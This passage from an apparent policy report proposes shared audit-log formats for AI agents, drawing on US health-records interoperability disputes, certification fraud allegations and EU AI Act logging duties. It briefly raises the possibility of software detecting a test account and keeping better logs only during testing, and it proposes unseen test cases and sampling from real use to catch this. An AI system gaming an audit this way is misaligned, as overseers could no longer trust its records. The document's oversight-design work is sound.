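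Later cases have given Epic's privacy argument more support, but not consistently. GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing in a court case involving Epic, according to Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*. Epic also accused SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic later dropped those claims. SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records.

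### Particle Health's lawsuit

Particle Health gathers patient records for other companies through Carequality. In March 2024 Epic complained to Carequality that some of Particle's customers were using records for purposes unrelated to treatment, and in April Epic cut off requests from some of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* reports that Carequality suspended two of Particle's customers for 12 months because they had falsely claimed to be treating the patients, and that Particle accepted a corrective plan with six months of extra oversight.

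Particle sued in September 2024, alleging that Epic used its dominance in hospital records to keep competitors out of "payer platforms", the software that insurers use to obtain and analyse patient records. A year later Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of the nine claims. She rejected the allegation that Epic had used its influence to get an unfavourable decision from Carequality, and called the corrective plan "entirely reasonable".

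The main antitrust claims survived. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) lists them as monopolization, attempted monopolization and monopoly leveraging. Particle can also pursue a claim that Epic interfered with its contracts. But the judge limited the first round of evidence to whether payer platforms form a separate market, and was openly frustrated that the two sides couldn't agree on what their products do. Her ruling means only that Particle's allegations, if proven, could amount to a violation.

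Reuters mentioned the lawsuit again in August 2026 without reporting an outcome. That article, *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026), mainly reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how Epic grants or withholds access to data, according to two unnamed sources. The commission declined to comment. *Texas Files Antitrust Suit Against Epic Systems Over Health Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Texas brought its own antitrust suit in December 2025. Epic denies behaving anticompetitively and argues that hospitals, not Epic, control access to the records.

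None of this establishes schema capture, even if every allegation is true, because the reported disputes concern who may obtain records, not which fields HL7's formats contain. Epic could also be sincerely concerned about privacy and benefit commercially from that concern, so evidence of misuse by other companies doesn't settle the antitrust claims. Vendors of AI agents could similarly adopt an excellent free log schema and still fight over who gets the records.

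### Nine years to enforce a ban

Congress tried to deal with such fights in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which bans "information blocking", meaning any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* explains that the ban has limited exceptions, including for protecting privacy and security. A software developer is liable if it should have known that a practice was likely to interfere, but a hospital or doctor is liable only for knowingly doing something unreasonable.

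Enforcement came in stages. These dates come mostly from Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Congress passes the ban |
| April 2021 | ONC's detailed rules take effect |
| September 2023 | Developers and exchange networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| July 2024 | The government finalises Medicare payment penalties for hospitals and doctors |
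| February 2026 | ONC announces the first letters to EHR developers about possible violations |

The February letters don't impose a penalty. According to Healthcare Dive (2026), a developer can first dispute the finding and then follow a corrective plan, and ONC withdraws certification only if the developer neglects the plan. Pitman and Franco (2026) note in *The Wait Is Over* that only developers received the notices.

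By spring 2026, ONC had received 1,792 possible claims of information blocking. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) lists 1,407 (79%) against healthcare providers and 293 (16%) against developers of certified software. ONC doesn't verify these allegations before counting them. Patients made most of the complaints, and a patient who can't get her record sees the hospital that refused but not the software behind it. Agent users will probably likewise complain about the airline, even when vendor C's product caused the problem.

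Olsen (2026) reports in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* that fewer exchange organisations now encounter information blocking, although some companies may still do it often. The decline doesn't prove that the ban worked, since developers had faced little enforcement.

### The case for letting vendors lead

In December 2014 HL7 started the Argonaut Project to make FHIR usable quickly. Epic, Cerner, Meditech, McKesson and athenahealth backed it, along with hospital groups such as the Mayo Clinic and Intermountain. FHIR was still a trial standard, and few products supported it. The group took on the modest task of letting an app request a defined set of a patient's data with the patient's permission. Its engineers wrote a guide and tested it on their own systems. The US Core profiles grew out of that guide, and Apple used the guide in 2018 to bring hospital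 records to the iPhone.

Argonaut is a strong argument against treating large vendors as a threat. Vendors' engineers know which values their software can supply and which would take years to add, and the vendors can put a specification into products people already use. Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech together supply about 80% of US acute-care hospitals, so agreement among these three companies can spread a format further than years of work by independent experts. HL7's version 3 had a more rigorous design than FHIR but far fewer willing implementers. An agent schema written by auditors alone could easily be well designed and still produce no logs because no vendor implements it.

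Market concentration made Argonaut effective, though it also worries Epic's critics. A committee that excluded the leading agent vendors to keep them from controlling the schema would probably produce a format those vendors ignored.

But the vendors in Argonaut had to follow federal certification rules from 2015, which required products to give apps access to a common set of patient data. The government had largely decided what to share, and the vendors worked out how. Progress has been slower on letting apps send data back to hospitals. In October 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) still described a move "beyond read-only interactions" as a future priority. The slow progress isn't necessarily the vendors' fault, because an outside app that writes to a medical record can harm a patient.

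### Who is writing the agent-log formats

OpenTelemetry belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Engineers at Microsoft wrote about the AI conventions on the project's blog in December 2024, and engineers at IBM and Google did so in March 2025. All three companies sell AI services and monitoring tools. But writing a blog post doesn't give anyone the right to approve changes, and engineers change employers. Showing that one company controls the conventions would require the current list of maintainers and a record of which changes they accepted and refused.

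Gaps such as the missing approval field most likely exist because engineers designed the conventions for other engineers. The much-criticised choice to leave message content out by default even costs some vendors money, because many monitoring companies charge by the volume of data.

The commercial interest behind TRACE, the format for hardware-backed evidence, is easier to identify. Poireault reports that OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it, and AMD and Intel make processors that support it. If regulators required TRACE records, operators would have to buy or rent such products.

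That is a reason to watch TRACE, but it doesn't amount to capture. The specification builds on existing internet standards, nobody has to use it, and its backers include competing chipmakers. The technical work will take place in the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders in 2024 included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Linux Foundation has promised neutral governance, and that promise will be tested when somebody proposes a cheaper form of evidence that doesn't need special hardware.

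The Agent Audit Trail has one author, Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI Ltd. One clue to the company's influence on the format is the compulsory `trust_level` field, whose scale comes from a specification called MCPS. An agent needs a "passport" from a "Trust Authority" to reach the middle level. An operator with its own good identity system would have to fit it into that scale or report a low level of trust.

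The draft's dependency on passports would clearly favour one product if CyberSecAI sold passports or controlled who could issue them. Without evidence of either, it is only something a committee should question before adopting the field. Sharif also plans public registries for action types and outcomes, so his company would no longer control those lists, and he revised the draft after outside developers criticised it. An individual draft binds nobody, so there is not yet a standard for any company to control.

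Other drafts come from people with a less obvious interest in selling compliance tools. Kühlewind has long worked at Ericsson, which makes network equipment, and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute.

The IETF working group's draft rules on agents' permissions are further along. They don't require audit records to include an action's arguments, which harms auditors, but nobody has shown that a vendor blocked this detail or gave a false reason for leaving it out. Someone could find out by proposing a required field for the arguments, with a code for withheld values, and reading the objections on the group's public mailing list.

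### Remedies and how they have worked

Auditors and consumer groups need more than seats on the committee because, as the attendance figures above show, members who can't afford to attend can't use their votes. The EU pays consumer and environmental groups to take part in European standards work, although they generally can't vote on the final text. An agent-log committee should both pay auditors and consumer groups to take part and let them vote. It could also require majorities of both the whole committee and the auditors' representatives to remove a core field or make it optional.

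Publishing votes and reasons doesn't prevent capture, but nobody can detect it reliably without them. Carequality decided the dispute between Epic and Particle in August 2024, and outsiders saw only a redacted version of the decision in October. A judge later found the corrective plan reasonable, but hospitals and patients had to wait for a lawsuit to learn much about a decision on who could use a national network.

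Making the specification free costs little and has a good record, though a standard can spread without it. HL7's version 2 became widespread while HL7 was still charging, so price evidently didn't deter vendors. Price matters more to people who read a standard occasionally. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission should have granted public access to four safety standards, mostly for toys, because they were part of EU law. A logging standard that the EU adopted under the AI Act would have a similar claim to be public.

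A public register of extensions addresses private add-ons. FHIR's published definitions explain what an extension means but don't require anyone to share its contents. For agent logs, the committee could refuse to call a product conforming if its records contain an unregistered extension. When three vendors register extensions for the same fact, the committee should have to vote on adding it to the core.

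Unlike the other remedies, a regulator with the power to add fields can overrule a vendor majority. ONC did roughly this in 2020, when it required access for apps despite Epic's campaign. But a regulator can also remove requirements. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC has removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revised another seven, and expects to save $1.5 billion. It postponed decisions on changes to the information-blocking rules.

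ONC argues that fewer requirements will let more companies compete, which is plausible for small vendors. If meeting a requirement costs $500,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers has to recover $500 from each, while a vendor with ten has to recover $50,000 from each. A long list of compulsory fields could therefore protect the incumbents it was supposed to restrain, which is another reason to keep the core small.

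Regulators also have to keep paying for supervision. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ONC awarded a new contract to oversee the rules of TEFCA, the national framework for exchanging health records. By February the framework had carried nearly 500 million records.

The history of Argonaut suggests dividing the work between a regulator and the vendors' committee. The regulator could publish a list of the information every log must contain, such as whether the user approved a purchase, and give the committee a year to agree on the fields for recording it. If the committee failed, the regulator would define the fields itself. Under Article 41 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already do something similar for high-risk systems, by adopting its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver a suitable standard.

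## Getting vendors to implement the schema and testing that they have

A regulator can require every log to show whether a user approved a purchase, but vendors still have to build the software that records it, and somebody has to check that it works. The US government tried to get both done for hospital records software by paying hospitals to buy products that had passed a test of its standards. Hospitals bought the software, but exchange of records lagged years behind, and the government later accused one large vendor of cheating on the test.

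### Paying the buyers

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, they had to choose a certified product and demonstrate "meaningful use" of it. For certification, a vendor declares that its product meets the government's criteria, and the product must then pass tests by an accredited independent body, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. *Next Generation Phenotyping Using the Unified Medical Language System* reports that meaningful use had three stages with strict deadlines, and that those who didn't comply faced penalties from 2015.

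The payments went to hospitals and doctors, but they pressured vendors, because a hospital that wanted the money couldn't buy an uncertified product.

Certification also determined which data the products had to handle. ONC defined a common set of data elements and required standard vocabularies for exchanging them. *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* explains that the current set is the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), and that a product must capture its elements to get its data interfaces certified. By 2024, certified products also had to support SMART on FHIR, a standard way for outside apps to connect to a record system, according to *A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care*.

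Adoption of the software rose quickly in the decade after the Act, but data exchange grew more slowly. *Association of Hospital Interoperable Data Sharing With Alternative Payment Model Participation* measured four kinds of data exchange at US hospitals from 2014 to 2018. In 2018, fewer than half of the hospitals used all four. That share was growing by 5.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would not reach 100% until 2027, 18 years after HITECH.

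The study also compared hospitals in alternative payment models, which reward good results more than the number of treatments, to other hospitals. Hospitals in these models had more reason to share records, since repeated tests cost them money. They started with a higher level of exchange in 2014, but it grew at about the same rate as at other hospitals. A general financial reason to cooperate was apparently too weak to speed up that growth.

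*The Power of Patient Engagement With Electronic Health Records as Research Participants* likewise concludes that HITECH encouraged hospitals to adopt the software without adequately addressing the exchange of records. Hospitals could earn much of the money by using their own systems well, but exchanging records also depended on other hospitals and their vendors.

Companies are already buying AI agents, so they don't need subsidies to adopt them. A government or large company could instead make conforming logs a condition of purchase. To avoid HITECH's weakness, the condition should include a test with a second organisation's records. For example, a ministry buying an AI travel agent could withhold the last 10% of the price until an outside reviewer has linked the agent's records of one trip to an airline's.

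### Passing the test without the feature

eClinicalWorks was one of the largest US vendors of electronic health records. In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it, among other things, of obtaining certification by deception. One criterion required products to use standardised drug codes. The software should have been able to retrieve any code from a complete database. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company had simply typed the 16 codes needed for the test into its software.

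The government also alleged that the product's audit log did not accurately record what users did, and that the product did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's system. All of these remain allegations because the settlement included no finding of liability.

A fixed list of test codes made the alleged trick possible. If the tester had drawn one code at random from a list of 1,000, it would have had a 1.6% chance of being one of the 16.

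A whistleblower brought the case, not the certifying body. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, filed it and received about $30 million. He could sue because hospitals' claims for federal payments depended on the certification, so a false certificate led to false claims. A vendor that cheated on a voluntary badge for agent logs would face no such risk unless a contract or law attached a penalty.

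The settlement also required an independent organisation to assess the company's quality controls for five years and report every six months. Customers could get free software updates or a free transfer of their data to a rival's product.

Products can also fail without any deception. D'Amore and colleagues examined clinical documents from certified products in 2014 and found that the documents contained errors and that the products expressed the same information in different ways.

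### Four kinds of test

The simplest test checks a record's form. A validator, a program that compares records with the schema, would reject the travel agency's `03/11/2026 10:14` because it has no time zone. Vendors could run it on every new version of their software. A missing record has to count as a failure, which is easy to get wrong. Kainan and Hershman warn that on GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, a check reported as "skipped" satisfies a rule requiring that check.

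A validator can't check whether a record is true. If the user approved a ticket and the software entered `none` under `approval`, the record would pass, because `none` is a permitted value. In the second test, the tester therefore triggers an event and compares the record with what happened.

| What the tester arranges | What the record should show | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for a refundable ticket and gets a non-refundable one | A substitution | `as_requested`, because the booking went through |
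| The user declines a payment | A refusal by the user | An error, as if the software had failed |
| The agent runs a deletion in test mode | A simulated action | A live deletion |
| The agent spends £30 under last month's general permission for purchases below £50 | An earlier, general permission | An approval of this purchase |
| The agent passes a task with a price limit to another company | The limit, in both companies' records | The limit in the first record only |

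The tester should write new cases for each round and publish the old ones for vendors to practise on. The test account should look like an ordinary customer's, since software that detected a test account could keep better records during the test than afterwards. The tester can use the same cases in the earlier method of testing with known actions.

As in that earlier test, 20 cases would be too few. With 60 cases, a product that records 95% of them correctly has only a 5% chance of a perfect score.

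The third test is a connectathon, an event at which vendors connect their systems and exchange records live. Twelve vendors can form 132 (12 × 11) pairings of an agent that hands over a task and an agent that receives it. Six pairs can work at once, so at 20 minutes each, all the pairings would take 22 rounds, or just over seven hours. Some handoffs should go through a service that doesn't support the schema, to check whether the task identifier still reaches the receiving agent.

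Connectathons can miss ambiguities that matter for auditing. An engineer who doesn't understand another's record can ask across the table, and they will probably agree on a meaning in a minute or two, but an auditor who reads the record a year later can't do that. At the end of each event, someone who took no part in it should therefore try to reconstruct a few of the tasks from the records alone, and anything she needs explained is a gap in the specification.

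The fourth test checks logs from products in real use against a sample drawn from a source outside the log, such as the operator's bank statement for purchases. If the tester picks 200 payments at random from the statement and finds all of them in the log, the log is probably missing fewer than 1.5% of payments. The tester should repeat the test after major updates.

Test cases the vendor had not seen would have exposed the 16 hard-coded drug codes immediately. Detecting the audit log's faults might have required a sample from real use, since software can record a few scripted actions correctly and still lose entries under heavy load.

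### The European duties from 2027

The EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duties to keep logs of AI systems, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's "provider" is roughly the vendor, and its "deployer" roughly the operator. This table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
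| 12(1) | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13(3)(f) | Provider | Where relevant, explain in the instructions how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19(1) | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

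Six months is the minimum retention period, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially those on data protection, can change it. A job applicant who learns after seven months that software rejected her could find that both companies have lawfully deleted the records.

The duty to explain the logs may be more useful to auditors than the duty to keep them. A provider whose system writes `result: 2` would have to tell deployers in the instructions what the 2 means, at least where relevant. An auditor could then ask the deployer for those instructions.

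The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Few agents will probably stay exempt for long because vendors update them so often, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

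The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to retain data and documents, and it can fine companies that disobey. A retention order would help when a log is about to expire during an investigation.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act could spread a shared schema without any new law. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and other components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these agreements. A schema committee could propose a clause requiring each supplier to record its part of a task in the shared format, and companies could use the clause before the AI Office adopts it.

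Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft wrongly states that Article 12(2) of the EU AI Act requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The final text requires only that the logs can record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, following the system's performance after its release, and letting deployers monitor it. The claim probably comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had a similar sentence that the legislators later dropped.

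Sharif also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1), although it comes from Articles 19 and 26. The draft cites another part of Article 12 for a duty to record the period of each use, but that duty covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The Act does list minimum log contents for those systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

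For everything else, they left the choice to providers. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* advises each provider to use its own risk assessment to decide what to log, and to choose the format as it does so.

### Two standards that list events

Standards bodies are filling in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and adapts it to the AI Act. National bodies voted on a draft of the international standard between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). In June 2026, Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The international standard may have been published since, though StandICT.eu's undated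 entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft.

The European standard will take longer. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. The standard will give vendors a legal advantage only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. The law will then presume that products following the standard meet the requirements it covers. Late standards were one reason the duties were postponed, so another delay wouldn't be surprising.

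Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 appears to fix a log format. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 and describes it as imposing no fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample data structure that vendors can adapt. The draft does call for some details that monitoring tools often hide, such as retries and what the system did after an error. The contents list of prEN 18229-1 includes clauses on which events to log and how to store and protect the records, but none on a common record structure.

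The European draft has two ideas worth copying. It counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a missing approval could be an event. If the harm from a system could be irreversible, the draft also requires logs to last until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

It also defines traceability narrowly. The logs have to let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked as the marketed version should and within its intended purpose. That wouldn't be enough for a customer with the wrong plane ticket, because every system involved may have worked as intended.

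These standards specify what kinds of event a vendor must log but not how to record them, so a shared schema could supply the format. Scoping notes for an AI logging standard, posted on the website of BSI, the UK's national standards body, suggest at least a common vocabulary and a schema that vendors can extend.

### The American initiative

In early 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols. Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST also asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to monitor them, log their actions and respond to incidents. Comments closed on 9 March.

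The initiative doesn't require anyone to keep a log. But the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often become part of purchasing requirements and financial supervisors' expectations. If that happens here, a bank could have to show its supervisor conforming logs years before Congress passes a law on them. Pillsbury advises clients on these matters, so it has some interest in their taking the initiative seriously.

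### Naming the outcome or the format

A rule can state what a log must achieve, or it can name the format to use. HL7's developers argued about this in a 2021 discussion of whether to retire fax machines and HL7 version 2. John Moehrke wanted regulators to mandate the outcome and leave the solution to the industry. He thought naming a solution always causes trouble later, because technology moves faster than regulation. Keeler (2021) replied in *Ending the fax (and HL7v2)* that a named format is fine if it has an expiry date, because naming a format gets everyone to use the same one.

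Both sides have evidence. American regulation still depends on a FHIR release from 2019, which supports Moehrke. On the other hand, HIPAA's audit rule, like the AI Act, specifies only an outcome, and hospitals can still keep incompatible logs.

If vendors can choose between approved formats, they can easily end up with logs that don't match. If each of the three companies in the flight example picked one of two formats at random, all three would match only a quarter of the time. Cooper Thompson, another participant in the 2021 discussion, similarly objected that adding a new standard for a job an old one already does makes it more likely that two parties can't communicate. That is another reason to reuse OpenTelemetry's identifiers.

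The best rule would probably combine the two. The law would state an outcome strict enough to test. For example, an auditor with the exported records of three companies must be able to find out within a day, without any vendor's help, who dropped the fare limit. A regulator would then name one version of the schema as the way to meet that requirement for perhaps three years.

An expiry date for a schema version disrupts agent vendors less than it would hospitals. Gino Canessa described a medical image archive that he had installed almost 20 years earlier. It was still running even though the companies that made it no longer existed, and every new system at the site had to work with it. Agent vendors can update their products in days, but their old records stay in the expired version. Auditors' software would need to read that version for as long as anyone could still dispute those records.

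### What it costs a small vendor

Buying the standards is the smallest expense. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 from €76.70. The European standard takes some of its requirements from three others, so a vendor would need four documents, which would cost about €300 if they were all the same price.

Engineers' time costs far more. If adding the core fields takes 60 working days and testing takes another 20 in the first year, a company with five engineers would spend about 7% of their time that year on the schema. Keeler also complained that having to support several overlapping health standards is expensive for record vendors and hard on the developers of small apps. A small agent vendor would face the same problem if Europe and the US chose different schemas.

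The amended AI Act lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. Article 12 has no such exception, so they still have to build the logging.

Small vendors probably should not be exempt, because exempting one leaves a gap in everyone else's records, as exempting the agency would in the flight dispute. It would be better to make compliance easier. The schema committee could provide a free validator, a program that converts OpenTelemetry traces, and a test agent that any vendor can connect to at any time. Small vendors could also have an extra year to comply, as long as they pass on the task identifier from the start.

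### An order of work

A body that starts now should leave legislation until last, because a law that names an untested format would also make its mistakes compulsory.

| Step | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect questions from investigators, regulators, customers and affected people, and try to answer them from existing logs | Existing logs can already answer every question on the list |
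| 2. Draft the core with at least three vendors, using a task that passes through all their products | One vendor can fill every field without changing its product, and the others can't |
| 3. Publish the free tools and practice cases | Records pass the validator, but two reviewers interpret the same record differently |
| 4. Hold connectathons, each with an outside reader | The reader has to ask the engineers what a value means |
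| 5. Persuade a large buyer to require conforming logs | Vendors offer the logs only in their most expensive edition |
| 6. Certify products with unseen cases | Nearly every product passes, but customers' logs are full of `not_supported` |
| 7. Sample logs from real use every year and publish the results by vendor | The samples show serious gaps, and no vendor loses its certificate |
| 8. Ask regulators to name a version, with an expiry date | The date arrives, and regulators extend it because nobody has tested a replacement |

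The first four steps could fit into 2027, before the first European duties apply on 2 December. Vendors will be rebuilding their logging for those duties anyway, so adding a shared format at the same time would cost less than rebuilding again in 2029.
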